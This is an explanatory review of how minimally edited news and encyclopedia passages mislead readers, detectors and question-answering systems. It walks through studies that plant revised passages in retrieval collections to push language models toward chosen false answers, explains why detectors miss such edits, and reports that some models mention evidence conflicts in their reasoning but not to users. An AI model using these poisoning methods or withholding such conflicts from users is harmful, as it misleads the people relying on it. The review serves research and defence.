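# Small edits that turn factual articles into false ones, and why they are hard to detect

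## What a minimal-edit revision is and how one might be caught

A minimal-edit revision changes as few details as possible in a true, published article so that the text supports a false claim. The true text is the source article, and the false statement the edit introduces is the injected claim. People can make such edits by hand, and language models, which are programs that generate text, can make them automatically and in large numbers. Since 2019, researchers have tested how well detectors, fact-checking systems and readers handle these revisions.

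Someone who fabricates an article from scratch has to invent the quotations, sources and background, and any of these can reveal that the article is false. In a minimal-edit revision, nearly all of that material is real because a reporter gathered it for the source article.

The field has no settled name for the practice. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) use "article modification" in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), where a model edited real passages until they supported a chosen wrong answer, uses "revise". Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, use "adversarial modification" for inserting generated text into documents that a fact-checking system consults. "Information manipulation" also appears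 in the literature. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a looser term, "rewrite", in *VEX-Bench*, a test of how much checking work model-written misinformation creates. They distinguish it from "fabrication" and apply it to any misleading variant of a factual article that still looks plausible, however many words change. A result about rewriting may therefore not hold for a one-word edit.

### From one number to a whole rewrite

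An invented passage of 60 words shows how small the edit can be:

> The Harrow Street bridge crosses the River Lenn beside the old grain market. The town opened it in 1931, after two winters of flooding had carried away the ferry landing. The stone for its three arches came from a quarry six miles upstream. About four thousand people cross it on a working day, and cyclists may ride across without dismounting.

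Changing 1931 to 1951 alters one word in 60, or 1.7%. The false span, meaning the exact words that are false, is a single number. A reader of the altered passage still learns correctly where the stone came from and how many people cross on a working day, and is misled only about when the bridge opened. Nothing in the passage conflicts with 1951. The date of the floods might, but the reader would have to know that date from somewhere else.

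Swapping a number or a name is about the smallest edit that can make a factual article false. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists date changes among word-level manipulations and places character-level ones, such as transposed letters or look-alike symbols, below them. Character-level edits serve a different purpose, which is to garble the text for the software while a person still reads the same claim.

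Adding a negation also takes one word. Inserting "not" after "may", for example, would make readers think that cyclists have to get off and walk. But a negation is less specific than a new number. "The town did not open it in 1931" denies the true year without supplying a false one. Negation therefore suits a deceiver who wants to reverse a statement, but is less useful to one who wants readers to believe something specific.

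Inserting a sentence leaves every original word in place. The 14-word sentence "Inspectors closed it for most of 1932 after cracks appeared in the middle arch" would add a scandal to the bridge's history. However, the deceiver has to write that sentence, which gives a style-based detector new text to analyze. Real edits can combine several kinds of change. In one example from *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, the model changed a percentage in a vaccine story and also gave the US health official Anthony Fauci a lower target for vaccine effectiveness than he had stated.

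At the far end is a whole text rewritten with a slant, which can change sentences throughout an article without falsifying its facts, whereas the bridge edit falsifies a fact by changing one word. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) examines news articles rewritten in a positive, negative or neutral tone. An expert compared originals with their rewritten versions and found the central facts mostly intact. The negative versions were the least accurate, mainly because forcing the tone had altered the content of quotations.

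### Why a deceiver stays close to the truth

Schuster and colleagues expect lies to stay close to the truth because a small lie lets the liar go on feeling honest and is harder to catch. They cite a 2008 psychology paper by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. In its first experiment, people searched grids of numbers for pairs adding up to 10, and some could report their own scores unchecked. Of these, participants who had first listed ten books they read at school claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, against 3.06 where cheating was impossible, so they cheated by about one grid out of a possible 20. Participants who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed only 2.77.

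That experiment has not replicated well. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated it, with 4,674 participants from 19 laboratories in the main analysis, and found that the moral reminder made no difference. The inflation among people who had listed books fell from 1.16 grids to 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. If hardly anyone cheats, the experiment provides little evidence about how far cheats are willing to go. The self-image argument also applies poorly to an operator who runs a program over a thousand articles and never writes a lie personally.

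The other reason, avoiding detection, has better support. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (Verigin, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 194 people. When choosing from a list of verbal strategies, those who rated themselves good liars picked embedding the lie in an otherwise truthful story more often than the rest did. These are self-reports, and the difference was not clear when people described their strategies in their own words.

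In *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025), 1,042 participants each wrote a true account of something that had happened to them and a deceptive version of the same event, then marked the lies. The lies took up about a third of the words, partly because the instructions told participants to alter a real event rather than invent one. The best of several trained models told the deceptive versions from the true ones with 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The texts it classified correctly contained more lies on average (5.31) than the ones it got wrong (4.43). The effect is small, but it suggests that fewer lies are harder to spot. Even so, the share of words taken up by lies in this study was about twenty times the share changed in the bridge passage.

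Schuster and colleagues also point to a long-lived falsehood on Wikipedia. The Warsaw concentration camp was a real Nazi camp where thousands of prisoners died. From August 2004 until 2019, the English Wikipedia article about it also falsely described an extermination camp that had gassed non-Jewish Poles. According to the European Jewish Congress, in *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*, the article claimed 200,000 deaths and was viewed over 500,000 times. The historian Bogusław Kopka had estimated about 20,000 victims. The journalist Omer Benjakob exposed the case in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. He argues in *The Fake Nazi Death Camp* that the false claims survived because of the true ones around them: there had been a camp, it had that name, and its history was connected to the city's two wartime uprisings.

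It is less clear whether anybody set out to deceive. *How to use or abuse Wikipedia for fun or profit* (Smallbones, Indy beetle and 3family6, 2019), an item in Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, traces most of the false material to Maria Trzcińska, a judge. Historians later rejected her theory about the camp. One veteran editor objected to any suggestion of bad faith, arguing that few people had discredited the theory when the article began. The case is therefore weak evidence about how deceivers plan, and a claim about gas chambers is not a minor detail. But it does show that a false claim surrounded by true ones can stay public for about fifteen years on a site where anyone may correct it.

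### Three questions for a checker

Someone who is suspicious of an article can ask who wrote it, whether it is true, and whether it matches the original. Each question requires different tools, and answering one may not help answer the others.

Provenance detection tries to determine whether a person or a model wrote a text. It often relies on stylometry, which measures features of a text's style without checking its facts. For the altered bridge passage, the correct result would be that a person wrote 59 of the 60 words, which doesn't reveal that the passage is false. Schuster and colleagues add that honest writers also use language models for autocompletion and editing, so evidence of a model's involvement does not distinguish lies from honest edits. Their own detector was good at spotting machine-written text but did little better than guessing when they reversed two statements in a New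 York Times article.

If the checker has the original, comparing the two texts is by far the easiest test. Any program that compares them word by word will find "1951" immediately. Without the original, the checker must first suspect that one exists and then find it. Even then, the comparison does not show which version is right, because a newspaper that first printed 1951 and later corrected it would produce the same pair of texts.

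Veracity detection is the task of judging whether content is true. Its most developed form is fact verification, which looks for evidence outside the article. Fact verification systems usually judge one claim at a time, so a whole article first needs claim decomposition, which splits it into statements that can be checked separately. The bridge passage yields about ten such statements, one of which is false after the edit.

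Next, as Du and colleagues describe, the system looks for evidence. Given the claim "The Harrow Street bridge opened in 1951", it searches its evidence repository, the documents it can consult, and ranks them by relevance. It then selects a limited number of relevant sentences from the top documents. A final model compares the claim with those sentences and labels it supported, refuted or "not enough information". FEVER, a widely used test set for this procedure, contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia.

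The procedure can catch the bridge edit if some other document in the repository gives the opening year. If none does, the correct label is "not enough information", as it would be for many small facts in local news. If the altered passage itself entered the repository and was the only evidence the system retrieved, the system would label the true year as refuted.

Question-answering systems are built similarly and share the weakness. A retriever picks passages from a large collection, and a second model, called the reader, works out an answer from them. Some retrievers match words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. Suppose the collection holds both versions of the bridge passage and the user asks when the Harrow Street bridge opened. A word-matching retriever gives the two versions the same score, because they have the same length and differ only in a year that the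 question does not contain. The reader then has two equally relevant passages that give different answers.

### How to read a detector's score

A small example can illustrate the handful of measures that detection experiments report. A detector gives each of ten articles a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four altered articles score 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the six genuine ones score 70, 55, 40, 20, 15 and 10. The detector flags every article that scores above a cut-off chosen by its user.

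Precision is the share of flagged articles that are altered, and recall is the share of altered articles that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low.

| Cut-off | Articles flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 57% | 100% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 5 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 75 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

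Some papers, including Schuster and colleagues', report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for altered articles and the F1 for genuine ones. At a cut-off of 50, macro F1 is 0.70. Accuracy, the share of all articles that the detector sorts correctly, is 70% at the same cut-off. Accuracy can make a useless detector look good, since one that never flagged anything would still reach 60% here.

AUROC, which doesn't require a cut-off, is the chance that a random altered article scores higher than a random genuine one. Four altered and six genuine articles make 24 pairs. If the altered article scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

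Precision also depends on how common altered articles are, and they usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of a newspaper. At a cut-off of 50, the example detector catches three quarters of the altered articles and wrongly flags a third of the genuine ones. At those rates, on a site where one article in a thousand is altered, about one flag in 445 would be correct.

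## Reversing statements in New York Times articles

Adding or removing the word "not" is a crude way to falsify an article, but it is easy to automate. Schuster and colleagues used it to test whether stylometry, the analysis of writing style, could detect machine-made falsehoods. Earlier researchers had some success using stylometry to detect lies written by people, because people tend to choose different words when they deceive. The Schuster study appeared online in 2019 and in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020, so the language models it used are far weaker than current ones.

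The attacker in the study wants to produce false articles in bulk. The defender gets a limited set of the attacker's articles and trains a detector on them alongside genuine ones. This gives the defender an advantage, because in practice they might have no labelled examples of a new attack.

### Where the negations went

The researchers took New York Times articles and changed an even number of negations, m, in each. A program deleted m/2 occurrences of "not" or "no" at random, then added m/2 negations elsewhere. This kept the number of negations constant, so a detector could not succeed by counting them.

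The program used GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to choose where to add negations. Given the start of a text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program sampled 100 places in the article. For each, it multiplied the probability of "not" or "no" there by the probability that the article's next word would follow the negation. It then inserted negations where the product was highest. In "The minister did her best", the word "not" is quite likely after "did", but "her" is very unlikely after "did not", so the program would pass over that place.

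One altered article, with m = 6, covered the confirmation hearing of Betsy DeVos, the nominee for US education secretary. The original reported that she did not know the difference between two ways of judging school performance, and one edit changed this to say that she did. Another edit reversed her suggestion that some school officials should be allowed to carry guns for protection against grizzly bears. A third had a senator say that a federal law was not federal law.

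Nobody checked whether each altered article was actually false. The researchers labelled all of them fake and all the originals real.

### The Grover detector's results

The detector was a version of Grover, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues had introduced in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Grover can both write and detect fake news, and in their tests the models best at generating it were also best at detecting it. As a detector, Grover turns each word of an article into a list of numbers that also reflects the words before it. A simple classifier then labels the article using the list produced at its end. Schuster and colleagues trained this detector separately for each attack.

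| Negations changed (m) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| 6 | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 73% | 47% | 65% |

With two changes, the detector did little better than guessing. Accuracy was the same at ten changes as at six, but the errors were different. Assuming the test set held equal numbers of genuine and altered articles, the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the genuine ones when the altered articles had six changes, and about a sixth when they had ten. But it missed more than half of the articles with ten changes. A version not trained on the attack performed very poorly at every setting.

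### Spotting one machine-written sentence

These results could mean that the detector was weak or that it was insensitive to small changes. To find out, Schuster and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish machine-written text from human-written text. GPT-2 Medium continued New York Times articles from their first 500 words, and the detector was used to distinguish these articles from human-written ones of the same length. A separate test compared texts written entirely by a larger GPT-2 model with human-written web pages.

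| Machine-written share | Accuracy without training on the attack | Accuracy with training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90% | 94% |
| Last 20% | 51% | 95% |
| Last 1%, a single sentence | 37% | 95% |

After training, the detector was 95% accurate even when a model had written only one sentence of an article. It could therefore detect very small passages, at least when a machine wrote them.

The comparison with the negation test is not quite fair, though, because a generated sentence contains many words that a model chose, while a negation edit adds or removes only one. The generated sentence also always came at the end, where Grover's classifier makes its prediction, whereas the negations could be anywhere.

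A companion test avoids both problems. The researchers took CNN articles that came with questions and answers, added a question to the end of each article and had Grover's generator write an answer. They discarded 29% of the answers as nonsense and labelled the rest true or false by hand. Finally, they removed the sentence in each article that contained the answer. In an article about Argentina's tax on grain exports, for example, the question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover's answer was Hilda Duhalde, an opponent of the president, but the correct answer was President Cristina Fernandez.

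The detector distinguished Grover's answers from human ones with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 71% when it had to separate Grover's false answers from its true ones, a task where always choosing the more common label would give 51%. Some of that success came from length. An answer counted as false if it contained even one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that looked only at length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy dropped to 62%.

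In both versions of this test, the sentence the detector had to judge was in the same place, but in one the detector had to identify who wrote it and in the other whether it was true. The paper's explanation is that people's writing style reveals when they are lying, while a language model writes in the same style whether its statement is true or false. If so, identifying who wrote a text can substitute for checking whether it is true only as long as honest writers don't use language models.

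In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector whose makers co-wrote the study. Pangram labelled 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written for hallucinated claims, such as invented quotations or wrong dates. They found at least one in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written.

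But human-labelled articles are far more common. If the two samples were typical, about two thirds of the articles with hallucinated claims would be labelled human, excluding those of mixed authorship. A Times article with a few altered negations would probably be labelled human too.

### How well people did

People also judged about 100 articles from the negation test, at m = 2. Schuster and colleagues highlighted the negations to show participants where to look. The participants' macro F1 was 0.74, against 0.53 for the detector. They recognised 91% of the genuine articles but only 59% of the altered ones, and would probably have caught fewer altered articles without the highlighting.

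However, when the researchers examined the altered articles that people had missed, they found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Leaving out the other 40%, where participants had less to find, would raise recall from 59% to about 71%. Those articles may still have been false, because the program had also deleted a negation from each one. But the test is a better measure of how often people noticed an alteration than of how often a false statement fooled them.

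In the question-answering test, one participant worked without outside sources and reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the gap might partly reflect differences between the two people. But one would expect outside sources to help, since the article no longer contained the answer to a question like the one about Argentina.

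### Why averaging hides a small edit

Many statistical detectors score each word, for example by how predictable it is to a language model, and then average the scores over the whole text. A simple calculation shows why averaging works poorly for small edits.

Suppose an article has n words. In genuine text, the scores vary independently around the same mean, with a standard deviation of s. Changing a word raises its expected score by d. If k words change, the average rises by kd/n. The average also varies by chance from one article to the next, with a standard deviation of s/√n. Dividing the rise by this noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

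(kd/n) ÷ (s/√n) = kd/(s√n)

If the averages follow a bell curve, the AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the ratio divided by √2. We divide by √2 because AUROC compares two articles, and both averages are noisy.

If four words in an 800-word article are changed and each stands out strongly, with d = 2s, the ratio is 4 × 2 ÷ √800, or 0.28, and the AUROC is about 58%. If a model wrote all 800 words and each stands out only a tenth as much, with d = 0.2s, there are 200 times as many words carrying the signal. The ratio is then 800 × 0.2 ÷ √800, or 5.7, and the AUROC is close to 100%.

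The same four edits are therefore harder to detect in a longer article, although wholly generated text becomes easier to detect as it gets longer. In the 800-word article, about 26 words would have to change for the AUROC to reach 90%. Watermark tests also add up a faint signal over many words, and they weaken in a similar way.

A detector could instead divide the article into 80 passages of ten words and judge it by the most suspicious passage, rather than by an average. If all four changed words are in one passage, the AUROC rises to about 73%. It rises no further because, among 80 genuine passages, one will usually look quite suspicious by chance. If the four words are in four different passages, the AUROC is only about 54%, which is worse than averaging. This method therefore helps more with a rewritten phrase or an inserted sentence than with scattered single words.

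The trained Grover detector cannot have been simply averaging either. With d = 0.2s, a 20-word generated sentence at the end of 500 human-written words would give an averaging detector an AUROC of about 55%, but Grover's accuracy was 95%. It had probably learned to give more weight to the end of the article. The negations had no fixed place for it to learn, and GPT-2 had put the added ones where they looked most natural, which keeps d small. Scanning cannot make up for a small d, because a changed word that looks entirely normal is no easier to find in a passage of ten words than in an article of 800.

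Later work that replaced names instead of negating statements fits the idea that more changes are easier to detect. In *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022) replaced every mention of up to three people, organisations or places in news articles. In one version of the test, GPT-2 generated replacements that suited the context. For example, it replaced the investor Relay Ventures with "Samsung" in a report on a startup's funding.

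A detector built on the language model RoBERTa reached 67% accuracy when one name was changed and 79% when up to three were. Jawahar and colleagues then gave it facts about the names from a knowledge base. This hardly helped with GPT-2's replacements, partly because about half of them were not in the knowledge base. The improved detector could also flag individual names as false, but it found fewer than 15% of the swapped ones.

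### Detectors for lightly edited text

Since 2025, researchers have paid much more attention to text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Most of this work is about harmless polishing, such as a chatbot fixing a student's essay. It is still relevant to small edits that make articles false, because it shows how small a machine's contribution can be before detectors miss it.

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human-written texts to varying degrees, then tested 12 detectors on the results. GLTR, an older statistical detector, flagged about 7% of the untouched texts as AI-written, and 27% of the texts in which a model was told to change only 1% of the words.

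That result may not show strong sensitivity to tiny edits, because the 1% was only an instruction and polishing can affect a text from beginning to end. In one "extremely minor" revision of a blog post, GPT-4o corrected punctuation and capital letters throughout, whereas falsifying a date changes neither. Some detectors also did not distinguish small changes from large ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts at the 1% setting and 9.6% at the 75% setting.

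*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate how much AI had edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training involved comparing each edited text with its original to measure how much had changed, but the finished detector needs only the edited text. It was 94% accurate at distinguishing human writing from text with any AI involvement.

Thai and colleagues consider some edits, such as a single added comma, too small to detect. In the training data, they labelled any text changed by less than a set minimum as fully human. Changing one year in a long article would probably fall below that minimum. One of their two measures of change ignores deletions, so that measure would count an edit that only removed a "not" as no change.

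Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, report a much larger test near the bottom of the scale, using 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. They first confirmed that 14 simple measures of style separate wholly generated text from human writing very well, mainly because generated text has a more varied vocabulary. Editing did not leave the same pattern. The measures distinguished edited from human text with an AUROC of only 80%, while the best version of EditLens reached 97%.

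But that version detected just 47% of the texts in which a model had changed at most 20% of the words, compared with 99% of those with 60% to 80% changed. A smaller version was less accurate overall but detected 75% of the lightly edited texts. Ten changed negations in an 800-word article are little more than 1% of the words, which would put the article at the bottom of the lowest band.

Shan and colleagues also found that the word "notably" was 27 times as common in edited text as in human writing. EditLens could use this clue, unlike the researchers' 14 measures, but reversing a statement doesn't add such a word.

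Other detectors are now designed to identify what the machine did, or where in the text it did it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) sorts texts into four classes by separating the creator's role from the editor's. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, Pangram now has a "slightly AI-assisted" category and scores segments of longer documents separately. Scoring segments reduces the averaging problem, but the categories still describe who or what produced the text.

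*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that estimates, from the edited text alone, whether a model changed each word. Its AUROC for this is 88.5%, a large advance on giving a whole article a single score. Because it scores only the words that remain in the text, it cannot mark deletions, which made up half of the negation edits. A light grammar correction also changed its scores only slightly.

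The detector doesn't respond to ordinary human editing either. In a set of essays, its average score for the extent of AI editing was 0.0109 both before and after people revised their drafts, compared with 0.594 for versions that a model had edited. Bao and colleagues count this as a success, since the detector is meant to find AI editing, but it would probably also miss an article that someone had falsified by hand.

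Some older detectors react to human editing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines academic writing by non-native English speakers before and after people improved the language. In 57,207 heavily edited texts, the editing shifted the scores of one detector, which measures how unpredictable the words are, by about 0.7 standard deviations. But it had labelled 99.6% of those texts as AI-written before anyone edited them.

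## Revising passages to support a chosen false answer

Deceivers usually want to support a particular false claim, which the program that moved negations around New York Times articles was not designed to do. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) tested this case. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a real passage, a question and a false answer, and told it to "modify as few details as possible" so that the passage would support the false answer. They then mixed the revised passages into millions of genuine ones and measured how many questions automatic question-answering systems could still answer correctly.

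### How the model revised a passage

For each question, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 write short, plausible wrong answers, then randomly picked one that matched none of the accepted answers.

In the paper's example, the question was what minimum effectiveness of a Covid vaccine would have satisfied Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The accepted answers were 70% and 70 to 75%, and the false answer was 50%. The source passage reported that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had boosted the immune system in 98% of cases in early trials. GPT-3.5 changed 98% to 50%. Because that figure was about immune responses and not Fauci's hopes, the model also added a sentence saying that he hoped for at least 50% effectiveness and that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had achieved it.

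The added sentence is about 25 words long and contains the whole injected claim. The changed number was unnecessary and gives a checker a second error to find. The source passage apparently did not contain the answer to the question, so the model had no single word to swap.

It is unclear how typical this is, because Pan and colleagues did not measure how much of each passage the model changed. The instruction alone does not guarantee small edits, as Saha and Feizi's 1% polishing test showed. The results below probably cover both one-word swaps and larger insertions. Huang and colleagues have since given 2026 models a similar task.

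### Four kinds of false document

The researchers compared revision with three other ways of producing a false document. In free generation, GPT-3.5 wrote a background document from the question alone, so any errors were accidental. In generation to order, it also received the false answer and wrote a document supporting it, so the result was a fabrication. In restatement, it phrased the false answer in ten different ways. These near-identical sentences were meant to mislead software and would look odd to a person.

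They used two sets of questions. One was a random sample of 1,500 from Natural Questions, a standard test set, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the evidence. The other had 1,534 questions about Covid news from 2020, with news articles as the evidence. For each question they added one false document without removing any genuine ones, and they tested each of the four kinds separately.

The revised documents made up roughly one in 9,000 passages in the Wikipedia collection and one in 1,200 in the news collection, where each passage is about 100 words.

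Each of the four question-answering systems paired one of two retrievers with one of two readers. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares meanings. The readers were FiD, a model built to draw an answer from many passages, and GPT-3.5 itself. FiD read 100 passages per question and GPT-3.5 read ten. The table shows exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system gave an accepted answer.

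| System | Questions | No false documents | Revised | Generated to order | Restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | Wikipedia | 49.73 | 42.80 | 42.27 | 30.53 |
| BM25 + FiD | Wikipedia | 41.20 | 32.40 | 32.87 | 14.60 |
| DPR + GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 37.13 | 27.33 | 30.07 | 23.67 |
| BM25 + GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 28.20 | 19.20 | 22.60 | 3.53 |
| DPR + FiD | Covid news | 23.60 | 19.30 | 15.65 | 11.73 |
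| BM25 + FiD | Covid news | 29.01 | 23.13 | 13.47 | 9.07 |
| DPR + GPT-3.5 | Covid news | 20.47 | 15.38 | 13.75 | 9.32 |
| BM25 + GPT-3.5 | Covid news | 32.59 | 24.67 | 13.40 | 8.60 |

A single revised document per question made the systems lose between 14% and 32% of their correct answers. Restatement caused the largest loss in every row. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 87%, comes from restatement with BM25 and GPT-3.5 and does not measure the effect of small edits.

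Exact match measures how many correct answers were lost, but not how often the planted answer replaced them. A system that gave some other wrong answer would score the same as one that gave the planted answer.

### Easy to retrieve, less harmful once read

A retriever that would have found the original passage will usually find the revised copy too. On the Wikipedia questions, BM25's top ten results included part of a revised document for 73% of questions, compared with 29% for documents generated on request. The top 100 results, which FiD took as input, included part of a revised document for 94% of questions and part of a generated one for 55%.

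Yet FiD's scores with BM25 were almost the same in the two settings, 32.40 and 32.87. Revised documents therefore reached the reader much more often but did less harm when they did. One possible reason is that a revised document may mention the false answer only once, in a text mostly about other things, while a document written to support the answer repeats it. Another is that the researchers split documents into pieces and counted a question as affected if any piece was retrieved, so the piece the reader saw may not have contained the false span.

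True evidence also limited the effect of the revisions. When DPR retrieved the passages, FiD's input included part of a revised document for 92% of the Wikipedia questions, but its correct answers fell only from 746 to 642. The 100 passages in its input mentioned the right answer 17 times on average.

Pan and colleagues conclude that questions with little reliable evidence are easier to manipulate, because the systems' performance fell more on Covid news. In that collection, DPR's top 100 passages contained the right answer for 58% of questions, compared with 83% for Wikipedia. Documents generated to support a chosen false answer did reduce performance far more on Covid news, but the results for revised documents don't fit the conclusion. With those, the systems lost 18% to 25% of their correct answers on Covid news and 14% to 32% on Wikipedia.

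Retrieval may explain the difference, since DPR placed part of a revised document in its top ten for 40% of the Covid questions, compared with 67% of the Wikipedia ones. A deceiver also has less to revise when a collection contains little about the topic. If the nearest real article is about another subject, as in the Fauci example, the revised version will still be mostly about that subject.

### The detector looked for a machine

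As one defence, the researchers trained RoBERTa, the language model behind Jawahar and colleagues' name-swap detector, to distinguish machine-generated passages from human-written ones. They trained it on 12,000 passages that DPR had retrieved for the Wikipedia questions and tested it on another 3,000. They trained a second version on real Wikipedia introductions and others that GPT-3 had completed. The detectors' scores are given as AUROC.

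| Kind of false document | Trained on the same kind of data | Trained on other machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Generated to order | 99.7% | 64.8% |
| Revised | 91.4% | 50.7% |
| Restated | 99.8% | 52.6% |

Even with ideal training data, revised passages were the hardest to detect. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that catches four in five revised passages would also discard about one in seven genuine passages, compared with about one in 850 for a filter that catches four in five passages generated to order.

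Still, 91.4% is surprisingly high for text that is supposedly almost entirely human. The edits may have been larger than the instruction implies, and the detector may have relied mostly on added sentences like the one about Fauci. GPT-3.5 also had to reproduce the whole passage, which could have left small traces in punctuation or formatting. The study did not test which clues the detector used.

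Much of the drop to 50.7% probably comes from training the detector on one kind of text and testing it on another, so the drop does not prove that small edits defeat detectors in general. The detector trained on other text reached only 52.6% on the restated documents, even though they were entirely machine-written and looked nothing like an encyclopedia.

The detector also did not check facts. In the first test, the false passages were all machine-generated and the genuine ones were all human-written. The researchers could have separated authorship from falsehood by including passages that GPT-3.5 had edited without making them false, for instance by fixing the grammar.

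### Warnings, votes and longer reading lists

The researchers also warned the reader model, GPT-3.5, that some passages might be there to mislead it, and averaged the results over five versions of the warning. With the warning, exact match fell from 27.33 to 25.47 for revised passages, rose from 30.07 to 32.53 for documents generated to order, and did not change for restated ones.

The fall is too small to show that warnings do harm. The paper's appendix gives scores for each of the five warnings on a random sample of 300 questions, and their average, 27.22, is the same as the average of the three results above. So the researchers apparently tested the warnings on 300 questions and compared them with a baseline from all 1,500. Scores on a random 300 would typically differ from the full result by about 2.3 points by chance, which is more than the fall of 1.9. The safer conclusion is that a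 general warning showed no sign of helping against revised passages. It doesn't identify which passage to distrust, and a revised passage has few features that set it apart.

Voting did better. Five readers each answered from a different group of ten passages, and the system chose the most common answer. A single false document can appear in only one or two groups, so its answer is less likely to win the vote. Exact match rose to 30.67 with revised passages, recovering about a third of the loss, and to 29.00 with restated ones, from 23.67.

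The size of this benefit is uncertain because the paper is unclear about the baseline. The caption of the table of defence results describes it as FiD reading 50 passages, but the baseline scores, 30.07, 27.33 and 23.67, are identical to those of GPT-3.5 reading ten passages that DPR retrieved. The caption is probably wrong. If so, the five voting readers together saw 50 passages while the single reader saw ten, and some of the improvement could come from finding the right answer further down the list. A voting score on the unaltered collection would have settled this, but the paper does not report one. Voting also takes several times as much computation, because each question needs several readers.

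When the researchers gave one reader more passages, the share of accuracy it lost to false documents stayed about the same or grew. They suggest that readers rely on a few highly relevant passages however many they receive. Longer lists also included more false documents. DPR's top ten results contained part of a revised document for 67% of the Wikipedia questions, and its top 100 did for 92%.

### When the model already knows the answer

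The systems in the 2023 study are now obsolete, and their best score on unaltered evidence was below 50%. A more knowledgeable model might notice that a passage is wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* by changing one value in real excerpts from Wikipedia, Associated Press reports and drug reference pages. They gave the model a single excerpt and asked it a question whose answer was the changed value.

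On questions each model had answered correctly without the excerpt, GPT-4o switched to the false value in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. Smaller changes fooled the models more often. GPT-4o repeated the false birthplace when an excerpt changed a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, another Crimean city, but not when it was changed to "Simpsonsopolis".

A model that distrusted every document would lose the benefit of the correct ones, which are the reason for giving it documents at all. When the excerpt was right and GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o took the excerpt's answer in 90.3% of cases. Some training data deliberately strengthens this reliance on documents. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a training set, replaces a name or other detail in a passage and counts the replacement as the correct answer. This teaches models to follow a document even when it contradicts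 what they learned earlier, which is useful when the document contains a genuine update but also trains them to repeat false details.

More recent models still tend to follow the document. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that all five could reliably answer unaided. Each question came with a document supporting a wrong answer. On most question sets, the models gave the document's answer more often than not, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less than the others. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it noticeably more often in their reasoning than to the user.

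In a second test, the models had to use false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A model wrote these documents from scratch, so the study did not test revisions directly. But a real article with one altered figure would probably count as highly plausible, and the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about small changes.

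A falsehood may also gain credibility from being placed inside a real document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues tested 20 language models on medical misinformation. One part of the test used real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted a single false recommendation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false claim in almost 47% of cases with discharge notes, against about 32% overall. They accepted misinformation from social media less often. The comparison is only suggestive, because the posts and the notes probably differed in their false claims as well as in their style.

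### When it doesn't

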